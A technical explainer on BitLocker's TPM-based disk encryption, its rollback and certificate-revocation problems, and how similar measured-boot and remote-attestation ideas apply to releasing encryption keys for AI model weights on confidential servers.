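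The attacker could try a boot manager that does not extend PCR 11, but that would be a different program, so PCR 4 would change. Under the other profile, the program would need a signature from Microsoft's Windows certificate to leave PCR 7 as expected. The two parts of the policy therefore depend on each other. PCR 11 keeps programs that run after the boot manager from getting the key, and the other PCRs give some assurance that the boot manager will extend PCR 11.

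The TPM can therefore release the key only between power-on and the moment the boot manager hands over control. Only the firmware and the boot manager run during this window, and they contain much less code than a full operating system. The window does not limit how long the key stays in memory after release. If a computer runs for months between restarts, the key remains in use that whole time, even though the window may have lasted only seconds.

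### Who receives the key

The boot manager has the master key before the OS loader runs, so it has to check whether to pass the key to the loader. It cannot rely on the profile's PCRs for this check, because the TPM has already released the key.

BitLocker's metadata lists the programs that may receive the key. There are several because the boot manager must also be able to start a memory test or resume a hibernated computer. An authentication code protects the list, and computing that code requires the master key. A thief who doesn't have the master key therefore cannot add a program without the boot manager detecting the change.

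The boot manager also checks the boot settings, which are stored in a file on the unencrypted partition. Microsoft's *Boot Configuration Data settings and BitLocker* lists 25 settings that BitLocker checks by default. They include the path of the program to start, whether Windows skips its integrity checks, and whether it accepts drivers with test signatures. BitLocker ignores many others, such as display language and screen resolution. An administrator can add settings to the list or remove most of them, but BitLocker always checks the boot debugging setting. When BitLocker relies on Secure Boot, Windows enforces the same settings and can correct a wrong value during start-up without sending the owner to recovery.

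These settings are data, and BitLocker checks them because they affect what trusted code does. A genuine OS loader configured to skip its integrity checks could be as dangerous as an altered one. The designers had to review the settings and decide which mattered for security, which is feasible for a list of this length.

An attacker might add an entry to the settings file that points to another operating system on the same disk. The boot manager might start that system but would not give it the master key for the owner's Windows. Microsoft advises against adding PCR 5, which covers the partition table, to BitLocker's policy. The boot manager's check on which system receives the key already deals with this threat, and PCR 5 would add recovery prompts for harmless changes.

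After the hand-over, BitLocker relies on encryption to protect the rest of Windows, instead of measuring the disk's contents and comparing them with expected hashes. The kernel, drivers and registry must all decrypt correctly under the disk's key, and a thief without that key cannot write files that do. Hunter added that this holds only if BitLocker has encrypted the whole volume, so a disk on which encryption stopped halfway is not secure.

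### Unlocking with a PIN or a startup key

PCR values describe the software that started, but they say nothing about the person who pressed the power button. A laptop that uses only its TPM will unlock its disk for a thief who simply turns it on, and the thief then faces the Windows sign-in screen. BitLocker has four unlock modes that make different demands on the person:

- TPM only, the default, asks for nothing.
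- TPM with PIN asks for a number that the owner has chosen.
- TPM with startup key asks for a USB stick that holds part of the key.
- TPM with startup key and PIN asks for both, so a thief who also takes the USB stick still cannot unlock the disk.

The PIN can be as short as four digits. If it were an ordinary encryption password, a thief could copy the disk and have a computer try all 10,000 combinations almost at once. BitLocker prevents this by making every guess go through the TPM. It hashes the PIN with SHA-256 and sends the first 160 bits to the TPM, which unseals the master key only if both this value and the PCRs are correct. Most manufacturers make the TPM wait exponentially longer as wrong guesses add up.

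If BitLocker requires a PIN, the master key does not enter the computer's memory until the owner types the PIN. Microsoft considers the TPM alone adequate against an opportunist with little skill or limited physical access. It recommends adding a PIN against a skilled attacker who has time to open the case, and concedes that on some systems such an attacker could bypass TPM-only mode at reasonable cost.

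Sleep mode weakens this protection. A sleeping laptop keeps the keys in powered memory and wakes without requiring the PIN. Hibernation writes the memory to the encrypted disk and locks the disk, so the owner must enter the PIN again. Windows leaves sleep on by default, but Microsoft advises organisations that worry about skilled attackers to turn it off.

A PIN is also awkward for machines that have to restart with nobody present. For these, Microsoft offers Network Unlock. When the computer starts on a wired company network, a server supplies the second factor in place of the PIN. If it starts anywhere else, it asks for the PIN. The TPM checks the PCRs locally in both cases, so the server does not have to examine the computer's measurements.

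Computers without a TPM can use BitLocker with a startup key alone. In that case no component checks the boot sequence before the disk unlocks.

### Recovery without the TPM

Because BitLocker releases the key only to an exact boot state, it sometimes locks out the disk's owner. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists common causes, including a firmware upgrade, a new motherboard, a change to the partition table, too many wrong PINs, docking or undocking a laptop, and letting a smart battery run completely flat. The list does not separate the two profiles, and some causes apply to only one of them. Microsoft's own updates can also cause lockouts. Clubic's *Deux mois plus tard, Microsoft corrige enfin le bug Windows* (2026) reports that an April 2026 update made some Windows Server 2025 machines require the recovery key at restart until Microsoft fixed the problem in June.

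The recovery password has 48 digits in eight blocks of six, and each block contains a check that catches typing errors. BitLocker derives a key from the password and uses it to decrypt the recovery copy of the master key. An owner can instead keep a recovery key on a USB stick, and an organisation can hold a certificate that unlocks all of its disks. None of these methods uses the TPM, so recovery works when the TPM has failed or the owner has moved the disk to another computer.

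The recovery password also works when someone has tampered with the boot manager, because it doesn't depend on PCR values. For this reason, Microsoft warns owners not to keep the startup key and the recovery key on the same USB stick. With that stick inserted, the computer would automatically use the recovery key to start, even if the measured files had changed.

BitLocker's protection therefore depends partly on who can get the recovery password. When Windows turns encryption on automatically, it saves the password to the owner's Microsoft, work or school account before it activates protection, according to Microsoft's overview for consumers. Saving the password first makes it unlikely that the owner will be permanently locked out, but it also means that anyone who gets into the account can unlock the disk without the TPM releasing the key.

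When an organisation's computer goes into recovery, checks by staff replace the boot measurement. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery process* recommends that the help desk verify the caller's identity, confirm that the laptop is theirs, and look into why it went into recovery before reading out the password, since an intended firmware upgrade and malicious software can both trigger recovery. Organisations can also have their computers replace the password automatically after each use, so that a caller who wrote it down cannot use it again.

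When the owner enters the recovery password, BitLocker unlocks the disk and resets the expected measurements to match the computer's current configuration. If the owner has moved the disk to a new computer, BitLocker binds it to that computer's TPM, and moving it back leads to another recovery prompt.

### Suspending protection for an update

Owners who know a change is coming can avoid the recovery prompt by suspending BitLocker. The disk stays encrypted, but BitLocker encrypts a copy of the master key with a clear key, an encryption key stored unprotected on the disk. The boot manager, or anyone else who has the disk, can then unlock it whatever the PCRs contain.

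Microsoft's procedure for a firmware update is to suspend BitLocker, apply the update, restart, and then resume BitLocker. The restart has to come before resuming because the new firmware produces its measurements only when it runs. On resuming, BitLocker seals the master key to the new PCR values and erases the clear key. The method goes back to Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Drive Encryption Frequently Asked Questions* for Vista, which called it disabling BitLocker. According to Microsoft's later documentation, BitLocker now also changes the master key, but the key that encrypts the sectors stays the same.

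Most updates don't require the owner to suspend BitLocker. Windows handles its own updates, and under the profile with PCR 7, a firmware update requires suspension only if it changes the Secure Boot policy. The main exceptions are firmware and Secure Boot changes that come from outside Microsoft's update system.

Suspension normally ends at the next restart, which keeps the unprotected period short. Some updates restart the computer several times, so an administrator can set how many restarts the suspension lasts. Microsoft's *Prompted for BitLocker recovery key after installing updates* says to choose more than two restarts for firmware updates on Surface devices, and warns that the suspension may put data at risk.

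Computers that encrypt their disks automatically start in the same unprotected state. Windows begins encrypting the disk during first-time set-up, but protection stays suspended until the user signs in with a Microsoft or work account. Until then, anyone who has the laptop can read the disk, even if it is fully encrypted.

When BitLocker resumes, it takes the computer's current measurements as the expected ones, without comparing them with a list from the manufacturer. If somebody had installed malicious firmware during the suspension, a policy with PCR 0 would from then on release the key to that firmware, and restoring the genuine version would trigger the recovery prompt.

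## What counts as expected: exact hashes, trusted signers and updates

When BitLocker resumes, it adopts the current measurements as the expected ones. This suits a single laptop whose owner knows what has just changed on it, but not a company with thousands of machines or a customer judging someone else's server. They need a reference value, which is an expected measurement chosen in advance for use in a policy.

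A reference value can be the exact hash of a program or the identity of its signer. The choice determines what happens to a sealed key when somebody updates the software or restores an old version.

### Exact hashes in PCR 4, signers in PCR 7

An exact hash identifies one file. If a vendor changes a single byte to fix a bug, the old reference value no longer matches. A signer's identity covers every file signed with the signer's key, including files the vendor has since replaced and files it has not yet written.

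PCR 4 holds the boot manager's exact hash, while PCR 7 largely identifies its signer. PCR 7 also covers the rest of the Secure Boot policy, so it can change even when the signer has not.

In the toy example from the earlier sections, the register for exact hashes stands at 12 before the boot manager is measured, and the measurement moves it to (7 × 12 + the boot manager's digest) mod 101. Suppose a register for signers stands at 50 once the firmware has recorded the Secure Boot policy, and the vendor's certificate has a digest of 20. Any boot manager from that vendor then moves the signer register to (7 × 50 + 20) mod 101 = 67.

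| Boot manager | Its digest | Register for exact hashes | Register for signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with a known flaw | 28 | 11 | 67 |
| Current version | 30 | 13 | 67 |
| Next month's update | 33 | 16 | 67 |
| Thief's altered copy | 31 | 14 | None: Secure Boot refuses to run it |

A key sealed to 13 is available only to the current version. Next month's update will lock out the owner, but a thief who restores the old version can't get the key either. A key sealed to 67 stays available after the update, but it is also available to the old version with the flaw.

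Putting back an old version is called a rollback or a downgrade. According to *On Secure Boot, TPMs, SBAT, and downgrades*, an analysis by the security firm Neodyme, rollbacks are the main weakness of BitLocker's default configuration. A fully updated computer still accepts older boot managers signed by Microsoft, including some with flaws that Microsoft fixed long ago.

With exact hashes, the owner can suspend BitLocker for each update, or Windows can predict the new PCR values and seal the key to them before the restart. Prediction works well for the boot manager, because Windows installs the new file and can hash it first. It works less well for firmware because, as Neodyme points out, the new firmware takes the measurements itself, possibly in a different order.

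### The 2024 attempt to use both

In July 2024 Microsoft briefly made BitLocker check both the signer and the exact hash. On 9 July it published an advisory on CVE-2024-38058, a flaw that let an attacker bypass BitLocker because the computer accepted older signed boot software. That month's fix changed the default profile from PCRs 7 and 11 to PCRs 4, 7 and 11, and resealed the keys on machines that installed it. Secure Boot would still run an older boot manager, but doing so changed the value of PCR 4, which kept the disk key locked. Neodyme's researcher discovered the profile change when a colleague could not reproduce an earlier demonstration of the weakness.

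Some owners then saw the recovery screen when they started their computers. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in its August release notes and said it was more likely on machines with device encryption, the automatic form of BitLocker. On 13 August Microsoft (2024) updated the advisory to explain that the August updates disabled the fix because it was incompatible with the firmware on some devices. Customers who still wanted protection could manually apply a separate set of measures that revoke the older boot software.

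The fix appears to have stopped the rollbacks it was aimed at, but Microsoft withdrew it because of its effect on honest owners. Even a rare fault affects many people at Microsoft's scale, since a failure on one machine in a thousand would lock out 100,000 owners for every 100 million machines. An operator whose servers all have the same hardware and firmware is in a better position, because it can test an update on one machine and learn what measurements to expect from the rest.

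### Revocation and its limits

Another remedy is to keep trusting the signer but revoke the flawed versions. Secure Boot does this with its forbidden list, DBX, which can block individual programs as well as whole signers.

The revocation list has to fit in a small firmware store, usually 32 kB, which Microsoft shares with every other vendor. Neodyme gives the example of BootHole, a 2020 flaw in a boot loader common on Linux machines. In response, vendors added 150 program hashes and three certificates to the list, which took about 10 kB. With earlier revocations, and because of how firmware merges lists, the total could reach almost 15 kB.

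Listing a program's hash takes 48 bytes, 32 for the hash itself and 16 to identify whoever added it. A 32 kB list can therefore hold fewer than 700 hashes. Microsoft would need one for every flawed boot manager from about 15 years of Windows releases. It cannot save space by revoking a certificate instead, because the same certificate covers both the flawed boot managers and the sound ones.

Revoking that certificate takes only one entry, but it blocks every boot manager signed with it, good or bad. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out a safe order. The administrator first adds a newer certificate to the permitted list, then installs a boot manager signed with it, and finally revokes the old certificate. Windows enforces this order because revoking the old certificate first would leave the machine with no boot manager it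 could run.

Revoking the certificate also disables recovery disks, installation sticks and network boot servers until someone updates them. In a Microsoft blog post, *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, Ogbuanya (2024) singles out the network servers. One server supplies the same boot files to many machines, so the administrator cannot replace the files until every machine accepts the new certificate. Microsoft also warns that nobody can undo the revocation on a device that continues to use Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk.

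PCR 7 covers the forbidden list, so adding an entry changes the value to which BitLocker has sealed the key. Windows has to allow for this change in advance, and it has not always succeeded. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) includes a fix for a fault that could put a device into BitLocker recovery after a Secure Boot update.

### Version numbers

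A minimum version number can replace a long list of hashes. Microsoft tried this in May 2023 with a policy that blocked vulnerable boot managers by version, and used the forbidden list for those the policy did not cover. Ogbuanya reports that Microsoft then found several ways around the protection, so it turned to revoking the whole certificate.

Newer boot managers contain a Secure Version Number, or SVN, and the firmware stores another. When the boot manager starts, it compares the two and refuses to run if its own number is lower. For example, a boot manager numbered 4 won't run if the firmware holds 5. When Microsoft fixes a serious flaw, it raises both numbers in the same monthly update.

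The boot manager's code performs this check, so boot managers from before the scheme don't perform it and would run regardless of the number stored in the firmware. Version numbers therefore protect a machine only once it has stopped accepting the certificate that signed those older boot managers. Neodyme notes that an attacker might find a way to reset the stored number, but still considers the scheme strictly better than the old arrangement.

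Linux boot software has a similar scheme called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each component carries a name and a generation number. The shim, a small loader signed by Microsoft, rejects any component whose generation number is below the minimum for its name. The minimum can differ between the original version of a boot loader and a Linux distributor's version.

In August 2024, the same Windows updates that disabled the PCR 4 fix also raised the SBAT minimum, below which boot software is rejected as too old. Microsoft had not intended this to affect computers with both Windows and Linux installed. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 August 2024 Update issues* (2024) reports that the update failed to detect some of these computers, and Microsoft's new minimum stopped their owners from starting Linux.

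Linux developers have also argued about who should set the numbers and how serious a bug must be before the number goes up. Neodyme notes that fixes reach different distributors in different orders, so a version with a lower number may contain a fix that one with a higher number lacks.

### The replacement of the 2011 certificates

Microsoft had to replace its Secure Boot certificates whether or not it revoked them, because they dated from 2011 and were due to expire in 2026. The replacement depended on other companies because several parties hold keys. As Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains, the hardware manufacturer typically owns the platform key at the top of the hierarchy. Anyone who holds one of the key exchange keys below it can change the permitted and forbidden lists.

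Microsoft has a key exchange key on most PCs and can use it to add new certificates to the permitted list, but that key's certificate was also expiring, and replacing it requires the manufacturer's platform key. Microsoft engineers told an industry conference in October 2023 that some devices would probably become "un-serviceable", which Neodyme takes to mean that they would start but could not receive new lists.

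According to Microsoft staff, the certificate for the key exchange key expired on 24 June 2026, the one for third-party boot software on 27 June, and the one that had signed Windows boot managers on 19 October.

Expiry is much milder than revocation. Firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot program, so programs Microsoft signed before the deadline still run. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (February 2026) predicted that a machine without the new certificates would start normally and still receive ordinary Windows updates, but not new boot managers, additions to the forbidden list, or fixes for BitLocker bypasses.

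The prediction appears to have been correct. *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (Pixel Magazine, 2026), published on the day the last certificate expired, said most PCs would keep starting. Five days later, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that machines without the 2023 certificates still started but no longer received boot patches.

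Installing the new certificates caused more visible trouble than the expiry did. Microsoft had sent them out gradually, withholding them from machines whose firmware it was unsure of. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) says that the June update extended automatic installation to most supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data. At the end of June, Microsoft (2026) said it had paused installation on some machines with a known fault, and that others could not install the certificates because of their hardware or firmware.

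WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) described the faults in July. Some firmware overwrote the permitted list instead of adding to it. This removed the old certificate, so the firmware rejected the boot manager and the computer would not start. Other machines got stuck at a BitLocker screen. Boards that the manufacturer no longer supports will probably never get corrected firmware.

In April, some Windows 11 machines with an unusual BitLocker policy needed the recovery key once, after the boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate became available to them. Their administrators had required PCR 7 on hardware where Windows reported that it could not use PCR 7 reliably. In May, Microsoft stopped offering the new boot manager to machines with this policy until administrators changed the policy or suspended BitLocker. This avoided the recovery prompts but left those machines on the older boot manager.

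These changes did not close the gap that the 2024 fix addressed. A PC that has received the 2023 certificate normally keeps the 2011 certificate on its permitted list, so it accepts boot managers signed with either. Microsoft plans to revoke the 2011 certificate automatically in what it calls the enforcement phase, and has promised at least six months' notice. As of August 2026, it had not announced a date.

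### Sealing a key to values that an authority has signed

A policy can also combine exact measurements with a signer. The owner seals the key to the public key of a named authority, and the authority then signs each set of PCR values that may unlock it. The TPM 2.0 standard supports this with a command called PolicyAuthorize. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner seals a secret under a policy that names the authority's public key. The policy contains no fixed PCR values.
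2. Before each software release, the authority calculates the PCR values that the release will produce and signs them.
3. The signed values travel with the release. When the machine starts, its software gives them to the TPM.
4. The TPM checks the signature and compares the signed values with its current PCRs. It releases the secret only if both checks pass.

In the toy example, the authority signs 13 for the current boot manager and 16 for next month's. Either value unseals the key, so the owner doesn't need to reseal it or suspend protection for the update. The thief's altered copy produces 14, which the authority hasn't signed.

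This arrangement can be narrower than relying on PCR 7. A vendor signs software for many purposes, and its signature on a boot manager means only that the program may run. A separate key for signing PCR values lets the vendor or the machine's owner decide which of those programs may also unlock the disk.

Rollback remains possible, however. If the authority signed the old boot manager 11 years ago, before anyone found its flaw, that signature still verifies today. The TPM can help with a counter that software can raise but never lower. Suppose the signed statement for the old version is valid only while the counter is at 1 or below, and the statement for the new version only while it is at 2 or below. Once the machine successfully updates and raises the counter to 2, the old statement no longer works.

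The authority must also be able to predict the measurements. Systemd, the software that starts most Linux distributions, supports signed values for PCR 11, which on these systems covers the contents of the Linux boot image. Whoever builds the image knows those contents exactly but usually doesn't know what firmware is on each computer, so they can't sign values for PCR 0 in the same way.

### Updates to an AI model and its server

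More parts change on an AI server than in a laptop's boot sequence. In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, and quantisation means storing its parameters in fewer bits.

| Change | Hash of the weights | Measurement of the serving stack | Possible effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changes, unless the new parameters are in a separate adapter | Usually the same | Anything from a new tone to new abilities |
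| Quantisation | Changes | Usually the same | Often slight, but uneven between tasks |
| Driver update | Same | Changes | Usually tiny numerical differences |
| New inference server | Same | Changes | Can alter default settings or the format of prompts |
| Return to a superseded model | Returns to an earlier value | Usually the same | Brings back faults that the newer model had corrected |

An exact-hash policy detects each of these changes if it covers the right files, but harmless driver updates fail the check along with hostile fine-tunes. If failures are frequent and nearly always harmless, staff may start to approve them without investigating them.

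The number of reference values also depends on how an operator groups the measurements. Suppose a fleet is partway through several updates and has three acceptable drivers, four acceptable inference servers and five acceptable models. If each machine reports one combined hash, the policy needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 reference values. If each part is measured separately, the policy needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and a verifier can see which part has changed. But the verifier then accepts every combination, including any that nobody has tested.

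A policy that trusts the model provider's signature accepts every row of the table if the provider has signed the files. Suppose a company discovers that its model gives dangerous help with some requests, and releases a corrected version. The older version's signature is still valid, so an intruder or a careless operator could load that version and pass the check. A standard format for model signatures, such as the one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), makes the signer easier to verify but doesn't stop the older version from passing.

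Version numbers also fit AI models less well than boot managers. A provider may serve several models at once, including a small one for cheap requests and an older one for customers whose products depend on it. Fine-tunes branch from different parent models. A single rising minimum version would retire models that the provider still has good reason to serve. The provider would therefore need a separate minimum for each line of models, and someone would have to decide which line a new fine-tune belonged to.

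A list of approved hashes looks more practical here than it does for PCs. A thousand SHA-256 hashes take 32 kB, which would fill the forbidden list on a typical PC but is negligible on a server. A data-centre machine also normally has a network connection when it starts, so it can request a current decision from another computer, whereas a laptop has to use the list its firmware last received. The model's owner can therefore remove an old version from the list, and the change will take effect at the next key request.

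### Who approves a change, and who can see it

A list of approved hashes is only as reliable as the process for adding to it. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, guidance for running models in confidential VMs, requires someone to record and approve new measurements before the VMs can get their production keys back. This applies to changes in the boot loader, kernel, drivers, start-up services, inference server and any configuration that affects the policy.

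NVIDIA's rule is the reverse of what BitLocker does when it resumes. A server with an unapproved driver cannot decrypt the production weights, even if the update was legitimate. The operator loses some availability, but malicious software installed during an update does not automatically become the new expected state.

NVIDIA's list of changes does not include the weights. The encrypted weight files can be inside the VM's image, on separate storage, or on a service the machine contacts after it starts. In the last two cases, a fine-tuned or quantised model could replace the original without changing the boot measurements. A policy meant to cover such changes must also list the hashes of the weights.

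NVIDIA has the model provider build the image but does not specify who must approve its measurements. If the aim is to keep the weights from thieves and the host operator, the provider is the obvious choice because it has the most to lose. Requiring two employees to approve each change would also protect the provider against a single dishonest insider. Neither arrangement protects a customer from the provider, which could approve a cheaper model as easily as a security fix.

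Giving customers a veto would address that, but most can't judge whether a new hash is acceptable, and they could delay an urgent patch. An outside auditor who has to sign every release could examine the files, but could also delay a patch. One compromise would let the provider approve driver and server fixes on its own but require the auditor's signature for new weights. This split is imperfect because a new inference server can also change the model's answers.

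The kind of reference value determines what outsiders can see. If a server reports exact hashes, a customer who records them will notice when one changes. If it reports only that a trusted signer approved the software, a new version looks the same as the old one. Signed PCR values can be just as uninformative if the customer learns only that the signature was valid. The signer could then approve a special version for one customer or one government without anyone else finding out.

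A public log that allows additions but no deletions makes secret approvals harder. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose certificates an issuer should not have granted. For AI servers, the customer's software could reject any measurement that is not in the log, so a provider could not use a special version without leaving a public entry. Someone would still have to read the log and ask about unexplained entries.

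For open-source server software and openly published weights, outsiders can obtain the files and check that they produce the logged hashes. They can't do this for secret weights. The log would show that the weights file changed and when, but outsiders would need someone with access to the file to find out whether the new one was a corrected model, a cheaper quantised copy or a different model.

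## Remote attestation and the release of model keys

BitLocker's TPM releases the key only if the PCRs match a policy fixed when BitLocker sealed it, and the TPM doesn't report the result to any other computer. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed report of its measurements to another party, which decides whether to trust the machine. That party might be a service that holds the key to a model's weights, or a customer about to send a confidential question.

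Attestation can therefore help even with an openly published model, which the operator can load without a key. A customer can refuse to send a question until the server's report is satisfactory. But the customer has to know how to judge the report and trust the maker of the hardware that signed it.

### The signed report

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for running AI models in the cloud, uses the standard names for the three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by releasing a key. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

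According to *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), an attestation report on a confidential VM typically includes an identifier for the hardware and measurements of the VM's initial state, such as its firmware, boot loader, operating system and application code. The TEE signs the attestation report with an attestation key, which software in the VM cannot copy.

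A signature does not show when the machine produced the report. In the example from the earlier sections, a computer with the expected boot manager has 13 in its register, and one with the altered copy has 14. Suppose an operator saves a signed report of 13 on Monday and alters the server on Tuesday. A verifier that accepted any correctly signed report of 13 would still accept Monday's.

To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements. If Monday's nonce was 58 and Tuesday's is 23, the saved report contains the wrong number and the verifier rejects it. Real nonces are much longer (32 bytes for NVIDIA's GPUs), so an operator cannot collect reports in advance for every possible nonce.

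The nonce limits the age of the report but not the age of the measurements in it. A server that started in March can sign a fresh report in June that still contains its March boot measurements.

### The attestation key and its certificates

Anyone can write a program that signs false reports, so the verifier must also check that the attestation key belongs to genuine hardware. It checks this through a chain of certificates, in which each key signs the next. In Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, a small protected program outside the VM signs the report with the attestation key. A second key, which Intel has certified, signs the attestation key. The verifier follows these signatures back to Intel.

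NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have a similar chain. According to Schambach and colleagues, the GPU generates its attestation key each time it starts and signs the public half with an identity key built into the device. The verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads the signed reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the measurements in the report.

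The chain ends at a certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof, much as a chain of boot measurements begins with code that nothing has measured. Someone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could produce valid reports for machines that do not exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks that a system inherits from its components. They also warn that if a key-release service verifies signatures incorrectly, an attacker could substitute a malicious program and still pass the check.

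### From encrypted weights to a loaded model

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular, and Anthropic sets out a reference design for releasing the key to a model. The model's owner first encrypts the weights with a data key and stores the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. The data key is itself wrapped, and only the key-release service can unwrap it. When a server needs the model, the exchange is as follows:

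1. The service provider's programs start the TEE and copy the encrypted weights into it. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so these programs also relay its messages.
2. The loader inside the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key-release service.
3. The loader presents an attestation document, signed by the hardware, that contains a temporary public key. The matching private key stays in the TEE. The loader also sends the wrapped data key.
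4. The key-release service verifies the document and compares the measurements with its policy.
5. If the document passes, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Small numbers show how this works. Suppose the data key is 5 and the service wraps keys by adding 20, so the wrapped key is 25. The TEE's public key is the pair (33, 3), which tells the sender to raise a number to the power 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. Its private key is the exponent 7. The service subtracts 20 from 25 to get 5, calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves 26, and sends 26. The TEE calculates 26⁷ mod 33 and gets 5. Even if the host could read every message, it would see only 25, 33, 3 and 26. (Numbers this small give no protection, because anyone who notices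 that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys of this kind use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

The public key has to be inside the signed document. If it travelled separately, the host could replace it with its own key and receive the data key. Including it also prevents an altered server from using another machine's signed document. The altered server could pass the service's challenge to a genuine machine and return the document that machine produces, but the document would contain the genuine machine's public key, so the altered server could not decrypt the service's reply.

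*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for serving language models, criticizes the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper for giving only a high-level overview and no deployable implementation. The criticism is accurate, and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper is meant to offer only design principles. Bartock and colleagues describe a working prototype of much the same exchange, which decrypts a small model inside an Intel TDX machine and runs it on sample health data.

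The prototype differs in who does the checking. The workload sends its evidence to Intel's attestation service, which returns a signed token containing the workload's public key. The workload sends this token to a key broker, which compares it with reference values. If they match, the broker requests the model key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy. An attacker who changes only the broker's policy may therefore still fail to get the key. However, the model's owner also depends on Intel to judge the evidence honestly.

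### Where the key-release service runs

BitLocker's policy is part of the sealed object, whereas a key-release policy is usually a setting that an administrator can change. Security then depends on who can edit the policy rather than on who knows the key, and where the service runs determines who can edit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the service.

The most convenient place to keep the model key is the cloud provider's own key management system, under the model owner's account, which often has built-in support for checking attestation documents. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the key's release policy to allow their own requests, then decrypt the weights outside any TEE. The attestation check would still work for everyone else's requests. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy because it runs the key service,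 so this option doesn't meet the aim of keeping the weights from the provider.

The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, which removes the cloud account and the cloud provider from the list of those who can release the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that seems too strong, because an intruder might compromise an administrator of the owner's machine. The owner then has to protect the keys, secure a connection across an outside network, and write code that validates attestation documents correctly.

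The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE that serves the model. The hardware then generates the key inside the protected region, and the key never leaves it. This is harder to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for secrets. The paper suggests keeping one TEE running continuously and storing the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure could then destroy the only copy.

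Wherever the service runs, the owner must keep its list of approved measurements up to date. If the owner retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old loader, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. BitLocker has the same rollback problem with old boot managers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

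### NVIDIA's design for models on a customer's machines

A company with confidential records may want to run a proprietary model in its own data centre, while the model's developer does not want to hand over the weights. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture offers confidential VMs as a way to meet both needs. The developer ships an encrypted model and a VM image, the company runs them on its own machines, and neither side gets the other's secrets.

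The design divides control among several parties. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven, of which these four matter most for the release of the key:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the contents of the VM image and the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
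| Customer | Who may use the service, what data goes in and what the logs retain | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The physical servers, their firmware, the network and the launch of the VM | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the VM's decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | The reference values, the verifier's policy and the key management system | Administrative access to the host or the VM, by default |

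The measurements cover the VM's launch settings as well as its software. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to try starting the VM with altered firmware or a different number of virtual processors, and to confirm each time that it does not receive the key. The appendix also tells them to test expired certificates and a GPU that is not in confidential mode.

As the expired certificate shows, attestation can fail on a machine that nobody has altered. The verifier has to refuse because it can no longer distinguish a neglected certificate from a bad one, and the model stays encrypted until somebody renews the certificate. The provider can also deliberately withhold the key by disabling it. The model will then not decrypt at the next start-up, although a server that has already loaded the weights does not need the key again.

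NVIDIA says the design protects against a host administrator who tries to read the VM's memory, an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on the disk, and ordinary debugging tools attached to the VM. It does not cover:

- a malicious VM image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the VM
- an application that records customers' questions
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
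- side channels, which leak secrets through things such as timing, and physical attacks
- an operator who turns the server off

Excluding malicious images weakens NVIDIA's statement that both parties can verify that inference runs free from tampering. The customer can verify that the VM runs the approved image, but the provider built that image. Excluding compromised administrators leaves open the policy-edit risk. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider loads the model key and the release policy into an on-premises key management system. If the customer's staff administer that system, the provider needs some assurance that they cannot change the policy.

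A confidential VM also has its own administrators. Schambach and colleagues point out that many clouds manage their workloads with Kubernetes, whose administrators can run commands inside a confidential VM with full privileges. The VM's measurements would still match the expected values. Their design therefore measures the AI application separately, releases keys only to that application, and disables memory dumps in the VM. NVIDIA's image addresses the same risk by disabling remote and interactive logins.

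### Joining the GPU's evidence to the CPU's

The CPU's report covers the confidential VM but not the GPU, which has its own firmware and memory. The host decides which GPU to attach. If that GPU had its protections turned off, the CPU's report could still pass verification even though the host could read the weights in the GPU's memory.

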